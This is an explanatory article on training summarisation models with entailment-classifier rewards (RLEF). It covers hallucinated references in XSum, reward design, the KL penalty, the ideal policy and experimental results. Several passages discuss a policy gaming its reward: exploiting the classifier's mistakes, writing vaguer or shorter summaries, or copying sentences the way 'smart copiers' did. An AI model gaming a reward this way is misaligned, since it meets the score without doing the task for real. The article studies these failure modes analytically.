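# Entailment rewards for faithful summarisation, and the cost of rewarding only the last token

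## What do entailment and reinforcement learning have to do with summaries?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a document while keeping its main content. A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, if it states nothing that the source document does not support. Language models write fluent summaries, but these are not reliably faithful. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of Google's AI Overviews in which one claim in nine had no support in its sources. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) scored 1,800 clinical-trial summaries written by three language models and found that unsupported claims were the main failure of all three. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes models that frequently add unsupported information even when they are given the source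 text.

One remedy is an entailment reward. A second model, the entailment classifier, estimates the probability that each finished summary follows from its document, and training adjusts the summariser to raise that estimate. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) built summarisers this way in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* and named the method Reinforcement Learning with Entailment Feedback (RLEF).

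### Writing a summary one token at a time

Extractive summarisers copy sentences from the document. Abstractive summarisers write new sentences, which makes them more flexible, but also means their summaries can include claims the document doesn't support.

It composes them in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them (about 50,000 in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI). At each step the model takes the document and the summary so far, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and picks one. The chosen token joins the summary and the step repeats. One special entry in the vocabulary, the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, means that the summary is finished, and when the model picks it the writing stops. The probability of a whole summary y for a document x is therefore a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

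$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{n} \pi(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)$$

Take an invented news article:

> The crew of the Skelby ferry found the engine room flooded early on Monday. The operator cancelled all six crossings that day and took passengers round the bay by bus. There were no injuries. The company expects the ferry back in service on Thursday.

Suppose the model has so far produced "The Skelby ferry missed its Monday crossings after a". It might now give "flood" a probability of 0.4 and "storm" a probability of 0.3. If it picks "flood", the summary can end "flood in its engine room", and all is well. If it picks "storm", the natural ending is "storm flooded its engine room":

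> The Skelby ferry missed its Monday crossings after a storm flooded its engine room.

The article doesn't mention the weather, so the tenth word makes the summary unfaithful, even though the sentence reads well and the other thirteen words are fine.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucinated summary as one with at least one span of words that the document does not support. Paraphrases and fair inferences count as supported. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. One of the paper's systems, given an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, began its summary "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The article mentions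 UKIP only as a party whose supporters Goldsmith hoped to win over, and the name "Nigel" does not appear in it.

A summary can be true without being faithful. There may well have been a storm at Skelby, which would make the summary correct but still unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues would accept a true addition if it improves the summary. But they found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were erroneous, which is a fair reason to prefer the stricter standard of faithfulness in practice.

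### How imitation can teach a model to invent

Researchers usually train a summariser to imitate human-written summaries, called references. They adjust the model until, given a document, it assigns a high probability to each token of the reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this training objective doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. If the tenth word of the reference is "flood" and the model gives "flood" a probability of 0.4, the penalty for that word depends only on the 0.4. It is the same whether the model gives the other 0.6 to "deluge", which would be harmless, or to "storm", which could make the summary false.

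The reference summaries can be unfaithful too. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, the main dataset in this line of work, which consists of 226,711 BBC articles. BBC articles open with a sentence that sums up the story, so XSum uses that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the document. But journalists expect people to read the opening sentence along with the article, so they don't need to repeat everything in it. If the Skelby story had opened with "A storm has put the Skelby ferry out of action" and never returned to the weather, the XSum summary would mention a storm and the document would not. A model could match that summary only by inventing a storm, and training it to imitate the references pushes it to do so.

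Most reference summaries in XSum contain claims that their articles don't support. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine the references of 500 test articles, and only 23.1% were faithful, even though a reference failed only if all three annotators marked the same word as hallucinated. Roit and colleagues, citing that study, say that only 20% of references are entailed by their documents. Their own human raters, working on 100 test articles, found support for 23.6%. An entailment classifier that Maynez and colleagues ran on the same 500 references passed 32.8%, so the human and automatic figures should not be mixed. Four summarisers trained on XSum hallucinated about as often as the references did, in 73% to 79% of their summaries. *Thomson* (2026) includes 1,250 items drawn from Maynez and colleagues' annotations in a test of whether a model can tell a faithful summary from a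 hallucinated one.

Two other datasets recur in the experiments. Reddit TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with the short summaries their writers added. The version cleaned by Stiennon and colleagues has 123,169 posts and keeps only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with their bullet-point highlights, usually three or four sentences that stay close to the article's wording. XSum summaries are shorter, averaging 23 words, and 36% of their words do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail.

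The usual metric on all three is *ROUGE* (2004), a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence the two have in common. These scores are easy to compute but barely penalise the storm error. If the reference for the ferry article is the "flood" version, the unfaithful summary shares twelve of its fourteen words. A faithful summary in other words, such as "Flooding kept a passenger boat from sailing at the start of the week", shares only "a" and "the". Maynez and colleagues measured how well such scores track human judgements of faithfulness, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. ROUGE-1 reached 0.197, while the entailment classifier reached 0.431, which is more than twice as high but moderate at best.

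### Entailment as a test of support

Entailment is a relation between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. By the standard definition, which NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011) repeats, the premise entails the hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. For example, "the operator cancelled all six crossings" entails "the operator cancelled some crossings", but the reverse does not hold. This definition is looser than the one used in logic, where the hypothesis must be true in every possible situation where the premise is true. Here, the hypothesis need only be most likely true, and the reader can use ordinary background knowledge to infer it.

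An entailment classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. This task is also called natural language inference (NLI). The classifier learns from pairs that people have labelled. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), for instance, provides sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or independence. For summaries, the document is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis. A good classifier would give the "flood" summary of the ferry article a probability near one. It should give the "storm" summary a low probability, because the article neither supports a storm nor rules one out, which makes independence the correct label.

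A faithful summary must pass this test, because a summary follows from the document if the document supports every statement in it. Passing does not guarantee strict faithfulness, since a summary can pass while relying on background knowledge that isn't in the document. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a journalist who writes "President Obama" above an article that mentions Barack Obama and the presidency without connecting them. They count this as a hallucination, although the average reader would readily infer it.

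A summary can also pass the entailment test and still be bad. "There were no injuries" follows from the ferry article but is useless as a summary of it. As Maynez and colleagues note, a document entails its own first sentence, so a system that copies that sentence gets full marks. Something similar happened with human judges. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers on 60,000 human comparisons and got what they call "smart copiers", which mostly lifted whole sentences from the input. They had told their raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Relevance and coherence therefore have to come from something other than the entailment score.

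But the entailment score needs no reference summary. It depends only on the document and the summary being scored, so the defects of XSum's opening sentences do not affect it, and a developer can compute it for documents that nobody has summarised.

### Learning from a score

Imitation needs a target text to copy, but an entailment classifier provides only a score. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for learning from scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after the initial phase of text prediction, describes its core as sampling outputs from the model, rating them, and optimising the model to earn higher ratings.

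In reinforcement learning, the summariser is called the policy. Given a document and an unfinished summary, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. At each training step, the policy writes a summary by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities. If "storm" has a probability of 0.3, the policy picks it about three times in ten. The scorer then gives the finished summary a numerical reward. An update changes the policy's parameters to make the sampled tokens more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. The policy learns from these rewards without being shown what it should have written.

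Training begins from a summariser that has already learned by imitation, because a policy that began with random tokens would never produce a summary worth rewarding. A frozen copy of that summariser, the anchor model, is kept for comparison throughout training. Because the reward covers a single quality, the policy could drift towards "There were no injuries" for every article about an accident. To prevent this, developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token the policy picks, the penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the anchor's, multiplied by a weight that the developer sets. If the anchor gave "flood" a probability of 0.4 and the policy now gives it 0.8, the penalty for picking "flood" is log 2, about 0.69, times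 the weight. The penalty is negative for a token that has become less probable than it was under the anchor, which slightly raises the reward, but the average penalty over the policy's own distribution is never negative.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy trying a variety of outputs instead of collapsing onto one, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the scorer was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, they found that the further they let the policy move from its starting point, the higher the reward went and the less natural the text became. But the penalty also makes faithfulness harder to improve. The starting model was trained on references like XSum's, so it has some of the habits the reward is meant to correct, and the penalty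 preserves those along with its grammar and its ability to select newsworthy content.

The entailment classifier was trained on complete sentences, so RLEF applies it only once, when the policy picks the EOS token, and every earlier token gets an entailment reward of zero. If each word of the ferry summary is one token, the policy made sixteen choices, including the full stop and the EOS token, and it receives one reward for all of them. The "storm" version gets a low reward, but the reward doesn't show that the tenth word was the problem, and an update that treats all the choices alike makes "Skelby" less probable along with "storm". A typical XSum summary involves perhaps twenty or thirty such choices, and a summary of several paragraphs two hundred or more. Working out which choices made the reward high or low is called credit assignment, and with a single reward at the end, the learning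 algorithm has to do all of it.

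## How is an entailment verdict turned into a reward?

Before RLEF, researchers had already rewarded summarisers for entailment, some using the reference summary as the premise and others using the source. The premise shapes what the policy learns because it determines which statements can earn a reward.

### The reference as premise

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used the reference as the premise. Their classifier gave each sentence of the generated summary a probability of following from the reference, and they averaged these probabilities. They justified this choice of premise by transitivity: if the document entails the reference and the reference entails the summary, the document entails the summary. Using the full document as the premise worked worse, which they thought was most likely because entailment classifiers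 had not been trained on premises that long.

The argument from transitivity holds only if the references are faithful. Pasunuru and Bansal worked on CNN/DailyMail, where references stay close to the article. On XSum, the same reward would often favour unfaithful summaries. If the cancelled ferry crossings are attributed to a storm in the reference, the "storm" summary follows from it and earns a high reward. A faithful sentence about the replacement buses earns little because the reference doesn't mention them. The reward measures agreement with the reference, which partly reflects faithfulness and partly relevance.

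Very short sentences were another difficulty, since a sentence with few claims in it is easy to entail. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiplied the average by a length ratio:

$$\text{Entail} = \text{average probability} \times \frac{\text{tokens in the generated summary}}{\text{tokens in the reference}}$$

With a 50-token reference, a 10-token summary with an average probability of 0.9 scores 0.18, while a 40-token summary with an average of 0.6 scores 0.48. But the ratio has no upper limit, so the formula also rewards padding. A 75-token summary with the same average of 0.6 scores 0.9.

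They combined this reward with one based on ROUGE by alternating between the two, using ROUGE for one small batch of training examples and entailment for the next. This avoided having to find a suitable scale for each reward, as a weighted sum would have required. For each document, the policy sampled one summary and produced another by taking the most probable word at every step. The difference between the two summaries' rewards set the size and direction of the update, which was the same for every word of the sampled summary, so credit assignment was no finer than it later was in RLEF. They also kept imitation of the references in the training objective so that the summaries would stay readable.

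The effect on entailment was small. The entailment reward raised the summaries' average entailment score from 27.2% to 29.0%, but a plain ROUGE reward also raised it, to 28.2%. The best overall system alternated the entailment reward with a version of ROUGE that gives extra weight to important words. It set a new record on CNN/DailyMail, with a ROUGE-L of 37.10 against 36.07 for imitation alone. Human raters compared 100 of its summaries with those of an earlier system and judged its summary more relevant in 55 cases and the earlier system's more relevant in 34. The instructions for relevance included avoiding contradictory or unrelated information, but the raters did not judge faithfulness separately.

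Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, also checked summaries against references, but without an entailment classifier. They summarised chest X-ray reports. A program labelled each summary for the presence or absence of findings such as pneumonia, and the reward was the share of labels that matched the reference's. This penalised leaving out a finding as much as inventing one, whereas an entailment reward does not penalise omissions. They added this reward to a ROUGE reward with fixed weights instead of alternating the two. On reports from Stanford's hospital, the factual reward raised a factual correctness score from 55.9 to 65.9 out of 100. As in the entailment experiments, ROUGE alone achieved more than half of the gain (63.2).

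### The source as premise, one sentence at a time

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization*, took the premise from the source. Their task was to summarise the answers that users had posted to a question on Yahoo! Answers. For each sentence of the summary, they computed the probability of entailment from every sentence of the input and kept the highest. The reward for a summary y with N sentences was the average of these maxima:

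$$\text{NLI}(y, x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{s \in x} P(\text{entailed} \mid s, y_i)$$

They had tested this choice of premise on 377 examples from news, each with one faithful and one unfaithful summary sentence. Their classifier scored the faithful sentence higher 89.8% of the time when the premise was the right source sentence, 78.6% when it was the whole article, and 85.0% when they took the best score over all the article's sentences. Because the classifier could accept only 512 tokens, and so might have missed the relevant sentence, they also tried starting the article there, which made no difference. This supports Pasunuru and Bansal's suspicion that long premises are themselves the problem.

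The same test showed that standard benchmarks are a poor guide for choosing a classifier. Another classifier was almost as accurate on ordinary entailment pairs, at 89.9% against 90.2%, but ranked only 71.9% of the summary sentences correctly.

Single-sentence premises have their own weakness because they favour summaries that stick to one source sentence at a time. For example, the summary "The Skelby ferry missed its Monday crossings after a flood in its engine room" is faithful to an article whose first sentence reports the flood and whose second reports the cancellations. Neither sentence entails the whole summary, so the maximum entailment score is low.

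On the Yahoo! data, the entailment reward raised the summaries' entailment score from 48.1 to 56.7 and barely changed ROUGE. When Fabbri and colleagues alternated it with rewards for ROUGE and for covering a wide range of viewpoints, the score was only 51.2. Two annotators still rated the summaries from the combined rewards as more faithful than those from imitation alone (4.13 versus 3.72 on a five-point scale).

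The result did not carry over to better data. In *AnswerSumm*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied the same entailment reward to 4,631 question threads that professional linguists had summarised. The model trained by imitation scored 0.74 for entailment. Adding automatically generated training data raised this to 0.77, and adding reinforcement learning with rewards for entailment and range of viewpoints left it at 0.76. There was probably little to fix, since the 25 outputs they read were largely faithful and close to copies of the source. Under 4% of the words produced by the model trained with rewards were new. The linguists' own summaries scored 0.46. Some of that gap may reflect real errors, but people who condense several answers into one sentence will do badly on a measure that checks for support in one source sentence at a time.

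### The RLEF reward

Roit and colleagues used the whole document as the premise and the whole finished summary as the hypothesis, so the classifier can combine facts from different parts of the document. The reward does not depend on the reference summary.

Whole-document premises had done poorly in the earlier tests, but this classifier was much larger. It came from *TRUE* (2022), which compared twelve automatic measures of factual consistency on eleven datasets. It is based on T5-XXL, the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's language model T5, and was trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a collection of entailment examples that people wrote to fool existing classifiers. It accepts up to 2,048 tokens, four times as many as the classifier in the Yahoo! experiments.

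The entailment model was good by the standards of the time, but far from perfect. On the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, it scored a faithful summary above an unfaithful one 77.9% of the time, and on another set of XSum summaries 83.8% of the time. No other single measure in the comparison did better on either set. The three best measures in *TRUE* all became less reliable on sources over 200 tokens, and XSum articles are typically longer than that, averaging 431 words.

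T5 produces text, so the classifier answers with a character: "1" if the document entails the summary and "0" if it doesn't. RLEF uses the natural logarithm of the probability of "1" as the reward. For a document x and a summary whose n-th token is y<sub>n</sub>, the entailment reward is

$$r^{\text{NLI}}(y_n) = \begin{cases} \log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) & \text{if } y_n \text{ is the EOS token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

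The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the highest entailment reward is zero. A policy that never picked the EOS token would therefore receive zero for every token and score at least as well as a policy that wrote perfectly faithful summaries. The fuller definition in Roit and colleagues' appendix prevents this by also applying the classifier when a summary reaches the maximum length.

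Suppose the classifier gives the "flood" summary of the ferry article a probability of 0.95 and the "storm" summary 0.05. Their rewards are log 0.95, about −0.05, and log 0.05, about −3.00. Because of the logarithm, a change in a low probability affects the reward far more than an equal change in a high one. Raising a summary's probability from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.69 to its reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.05. At a probability of 0.001 the reward is −6.9, and it has no lower limit. Training therefore concentrates on summaries that the classifier confidently rejects, and gains little from slightly improving those it already accepts. A faithful summary that the classifier confidently rejects also receives a large penalty.

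The other part of the reward is the KL penalty, with its sign reversed because RLEF adds it instead of subtracting it:

$$r^{\text{KL}}(y_n) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)}{\pi(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)}$$

Every token has such a term, including the ones whose entailment reward is zero. A weight α between 0 and 1 mixes the two parts:

$$r(y_n) = (1 - \alpha)\, r^{\text{NLI}}(y_n) + \alpha\, r^{\text{KL}}(y_n)$$

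Roit and colleagues used α = 0.1 for one variant of RLEF and α = 0.2 for another, so entailment has nine times the weight of the KL term in the first and four times in the second.

To see the sizes involved, suppose training has raised the probability of "flood" from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowered that of "storm" from 0.3 to 0.1, with every other token as probable as before. With α = 0.1, the totals are:

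| | "Flood" summary | "Storm" summary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of entailment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Entailment reward | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| Sum of the KL terms | −0.69 | +1.10 |
| 0.9 × entailment reward | −0.05 | −2.70 |
| 0.1 × sum of the KL terms | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Total reward | −0.12 | −2.59 |

The KL term now lowers the "flood" summary's reward more than the classifier's remaining uncertainty about entailment does, and it slightly raises the "storm" summary's reward because the policy has become less likely to write that summary. Neither effect is nearly large enough to change which summary gets the higher reward. But once the policy mostly writes summaries that the classifier accepts, the entailment rewards are all close to zero, and the KL term has more influence on which of those summaries the policy favours.

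### The policy that would maximise it

The objective has an exact ideal solution, which makes it easier to see what α does. The probability of a summary is the product of its token probabilities, so the KL terms of all its tokens add up to a single logarithm for the whole summary. With P(x, y) for the classifier's probability that document x entails summary y, the average total reward of a policy π is

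$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(1-\alpha)\log P(x,y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by α and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)\, P(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The numerator is almost a probability distribution over summaries, except that its values don't sum to one. Let Z(x) be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

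$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)\, P(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The objective then becomes

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\alpha} = \log Z(x) - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. This policy multiplies the anchor model's probability for each summary by a power of the entailment probability, then rescales the results to sum to one.

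The power is (1 − α)/α, which is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. If α were 0.5, the power would be 1, and by Bayes' rule π* would be the anchor model's distribution conditioned on a positive verdict. A power of 9 is like drawing nine independent verdicts on a summary and keeping the summary only if all nine are positive.

In the ferry example, the "flood" summary's entailment probability is 19 times that of the "storm" summary. Its advantage is 19 to the fourth power, or about 130,000, under one setting and 19 to the ninth, or about 320 billion, under the other. The ideal policy would practically never write the "storm" version under either setting. Much of this advantage comes from using the logarithm of the probability as the reward. If the reward were the plain probability, the same derivation with α = 0.1 would give the "flood" summary an advantage of e<sup>8.1</sup>, or about 3,300.

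The two settings differ more visibly in close cases. A summary at 0.95 gains a factor of 2.0 over one at 0.80 when α = 0.2, and a factor of 4.7 when α = 0.1. If the anchor model gives the summary at 0.80 three times the probability of the other, perhaps because it includes a newsworthy detail, the ideal policy still gives it the higher probability at α = 0.2 but not at α = 0.1.

The formula also shows when the anchor model can protect against empty summaries. "There were no injuries" may have an entailment probability of 1, but even at α = 0.1 this raises its odds against the "flood" summary, at 0.95, by a factor of at most 1.6. The anchor model would rarely write such an empty summary of the ferry article, and this small increase would not make it common. On a difficult article, the best informative summaries could reach only 0.5, and a safe, empty one would then gain a factor of up to 512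 at α = 0.1, compared with 16 at α = 0.2. The pressure towards saying less should therefore be greatest where informative summaries have the lowest entailment probabilities.

The derivation uses only the total reward of each summary, so the position of the reward in the text has no effect on π*. The ideal policy would be the same if a developer assigned the entailment reward to the first token or split it equally among all sixteen tokens of the ferry summary. However, assigning the reward to the EOS token can make that policy harder to find.

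Actual training only approaches this ideal. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over summaries and that training finds the best one. It also assumes that the policy samples summaries from its unaltered probabilities, which only one of the two variants did.

### The training loop

RLEF trains the policy with an actor-critic method. The policy is the actor, and the critic is a second network that predicts the remaining reward from the document and an unfinished summary. Both start as copies of the supervised summariser, except that the critic's last layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the vocabulary. In the main experiments the summariser was also a T5-XXL, so each run involved four models of about 11 billion parameters: the policy, the anchor model, the critic and the classifier.

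Each training step has three stages:

1. The policy samples summaries for a batch of documents.
2. The classifier scores each finished summary, and a comparison of the policy's token probabilities with the anchor model's gives the KL terms.
3. An update makes each sampled token more or less probable according to its advantage, which is how much better things turned out than the critic predicted. The same update brings the critic's predictions closer to the rewards that the summaries received.

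Roit and colleagues' formula attaches a KL term to each token, but in training they added up the terms and applied the total to the whole summary, which they found more stable. This leaves π* unchanged because the total is the same. However, no other part of the reward varied from token to token, so the policy learned only from quantities computed over the whole summary.

Training ran for 20,000 steps with batches of 32, or about 640,000 sampled summaries if each step used one batch. Only the critic learned for the first 5,000 steps, because it had never predicted a reward and updates based on its early predictions would have damaged the policy, which could already summarise. The learning rate for both networks rose from zero to 0.00001 over the first 2,000 steps. Rewards were not discounted, so a reward at the end of the summary counted in full for the first token.

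The two variants differ in α and in sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the policy draws tokens according to its own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly. For example, a policy that gives "flood" a probability of 0.4 and "storm" 0.3 would pick "flood" 1.3 times as often as "storm" at a temperature of 1, and 2.6 times as often at 0.3.

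| Variant | α | Power of P in π* | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEF<sub>L</sub> (low regularisation) | 0.1 | 9 | 1.0 |
| RLEF<sub>H</sub> (high regularisation) | 0.2 | 4 | 0.3 |

A caption in the paper's appendix swaps these settings. For RLEF<sub>H</sub>, the power of 4 is only a rough guide, because its sampling temperature breaks an assumption of the derivation. The two variants differ in both α and temperature, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two settings.

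Roit and colleagues chose the settings from a search over eight values of α, from 0.1 to 0.8, and three temperatures. Both chosen values of α are at the low end of that range, where entailment dominates. Each run took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU-v4 chips, and the 24 runs used 1,088 chip-days in total.

Some later methods don't use a critic. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) trains its summariser with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several summaries of the same input from the policy and updates it based on how each summary's reward compares with the group's average. The reward measures topic overlap and length, not entailment, and the KL penalty is a separate part of the training objective. But the policy still receives a single number for each finished summary.

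## What did the training improve, and what did it give up?

RLEF made summaries much more faithful, according to both human ratings and the classifier's scores. It also made them shorter and left many small errors that the classifier did not detect. Roit and colleagues ran their main experiments on XSum, starting from a T5-XXL summariser trained on the dataset's references, most of which are unfaithful. They compared this supervised model with two RLEF variants, RLEF<sub>L</sub> with low regularisation and RLEF<sub>H</sub> with high regularisation. They computed automatic measures on the whole test set, and human raters judged the summaries of 100 articles.

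| Model | Entailed (classifier) | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Length | Supported (people) | Main idea (people) | Concise (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Filtered | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| CTRL | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 20.9 | – | – | – |
| RLEF<sub>H</sub> | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| RLEF<sub>L</sub> | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
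| XSum references | – | – | – | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

Length is in words, counting punctuation marks. The other columns are percentages or scores out of 100.

### Gains beyond the classifier's own score

Entailment rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, the largest gain in the table. But this is the weakest evidence of improvement, because the same classifier measured entailment and supplied the reward. A policy that had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would also score well.

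Q², a different kind of test, selects parts of the summary as answers and generates questions to fit them. It then answers the same questions from the document and compares the two sets of answers. For the "storm" summary of the ferry article, it might select "a storm" and generate the question "What flooded the engine room?" The article gives no answer, which lowers the score.

RLEF<sub>L</sub> raised Q² from 41.1 to 54.8, so the policy did more than exploit the quirks of one classifier. *TRUE* reports that question-based and entailment-based measures work better together than either does alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ. But the measures overlap, since the version of Q² in *TRUE* uses an entailment model to compare the answers. Both kinds of measure also check only the claims a summary makes, so a policy can raise either score by writing summaries that make fewer claims.

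Two of the baselines used the same classifier without reinforcement learning. For Filtered, Roit and colleagues deleted every training example whose reference summary the classifier rejected, and trained on the remaining 60% by imitation. For CTRL, they kept all the examples but put a phrase before each document to mark whether the classifier had accepted its reference. At test time they always used the phrase for "accepted". Filtered raised entailment by 11 points and CTRL by 8, compared with 31 for RLEF<sub>L</sub>.

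Filtering probably did so little because the classifier is lenient. It accepted 60% of the training references, while human raters found support for only 23.6% of the test references. If the two sets are alike, most of the references that passed the filter were still unfaithful, and the model kept learning to add unsupported claims. RLEF used the same classifier, but it scored the policy's own summaries and no longer trained the policy to imitate references.

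Roit and colleagues also compared a much smaller, 220-million-parameter RLEF model with two existing systems designed for faithfulness. The classifier accepted 79.9% of its summaries, against 68.2% for CLIFF, which learns to tell references from deliberately corrupted versions, and 62.0% for FactPegasus, which builds faithfulness into an earlier stage of training. But the small RLEF model scored only one point higher than CLIFF on Q² (46.7 to 45.7) and seven points lower on ROUGE-1.

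ROUGE-1 also fell in the main experiment, from 45.3 to 41.8 for RLEF<sub>L</sub>. Some of this fall is expected if the training worked, because XSum has references that contain invented facts, and a summariser that stops inventing facts will match those references less closely. The same fall would be worrying on a dataset with good references.

The policy also hardly learned to copy, though the reward could have encouraged it, since copied sentences are easy to entail. The share of summary words that also occur in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, but copied stretches stayed short. A measure similar to their average length rose from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

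Based on these averages, a supervised summary had roughly 6.7 words that were not in its article, and an RLEF<sub>L</sub> summary had roughly 4.4. The average summary shrank by four words, so more than half of the lost words were ones the article doesn't contain. That fits a policy that mostly drops invented content, although some of the lost words could have been harmless paraphrase.

### What the human raters found

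Three raters from a trained pool of eleven judged each summary. They answered yes or no to four questions: whether the summary was comprehensible, whether the article supported everything in it, whether it captured a main idea of the article, and whether it was concise. They were instructed to answer "no" for even a slight deviation.

By this strict standard, the share of supported summaries rose from 27.3% for the supervised model to 56.6% for RLEF<sub>L</sub>. RLEF<sub>L</sub>'s summaries were more than twice as likely to be faithful as the journalists' sentences that its starting model had imitated. Nearly all the summaries from every system were comprehensible.

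Roit and colleagues give a margin of error of about 5.6 points for the 56.6%, which treats the 300 ratings as independent. The ratings aren't independent, because three raters judged each summary, and all three agreed about support in 60% of cases. Counting each summary only once widens the margin to just under ten points, which is still far too small to explain the gain for RLEF<sub>L</sub>. The smaller gain for RLEF<sub>H</sub>, from 27.3% to 39.0%, is less certain.

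The raters also found a main idea more often in the RLEF<sub>L</sub> summaries (78.0%, up from 61.6%), even though ROUGE had fallen. This is good evidence that ROUGE was a poor guide to quality here. It also suggests that the policy wasn't just producing empty statements such as "There were no injuries", which would have failed the main-idea question.

Conciseness had the second-largest gain, after support, rising from 35.0% to 61.0%, but this partly reflects the fact that the summaries got shorter. The guidelines required raters to fail a summary that included any detail not central to the article. Raters were not asked whether a summary had left out something useful beyond the main idea. The training helped readers who wanted only the gist, but the ratings don't show whether it hurt those who wanted supporting details.

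### Reddit posts and human feedback

Roit and colleagues repeated the training on Reddit TL;DR and tested the resulting models on CNN/DailyMail without further training. On both datasets, they compared RLEF<sub>L</sub> with published summaries from the model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences.

| Test set and model | Entailed (classifier) | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
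| TL;DR: supervised | 94.1 | 74.3 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| TL;DR: RLEF<sub>L</sub> | 99.4 | 77.6 | 36.6 | 26.6 |
| TL;DR: human feedback | 94.6 | 74.2 | 33.7 | 37.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail: supervised | 92.5 | 69.5 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail: RLEF<sub>L</sub> | 95.0 | 71.1 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail: human feedback | 91.5 | 70.4 | 32.5 | 32.7 |

On TL;DR, the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries, which left little room for improvement, but training cut the share it rejected from 5.9% to 0.6%. ROUGE and length barely changed. On CNN/DailyMail, which the policy had not seen in training, entailment rose by 2.5 points, about half the 5.3-point gain on TL;DR.

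RLEF<sub>L</sub> scored higher than the human-feedback model on both measures of faithfulness and on both datasets. But the models differ in more than their rewards, which weakens this as evidence for the entailment reward. Stiennon and colleagues used "Transformer decoders in the style of GPT-3" for the human-feedback model, although Roit and colleagues describe it as based on T5, like their own. The larger of those decoders had 6.7 billion parameters, against 11 billion for T5-XXL. The comparison also leaves out the supervised model from which the human-feedback model started, so we can't tell how much the human feedback changed faithfulness.

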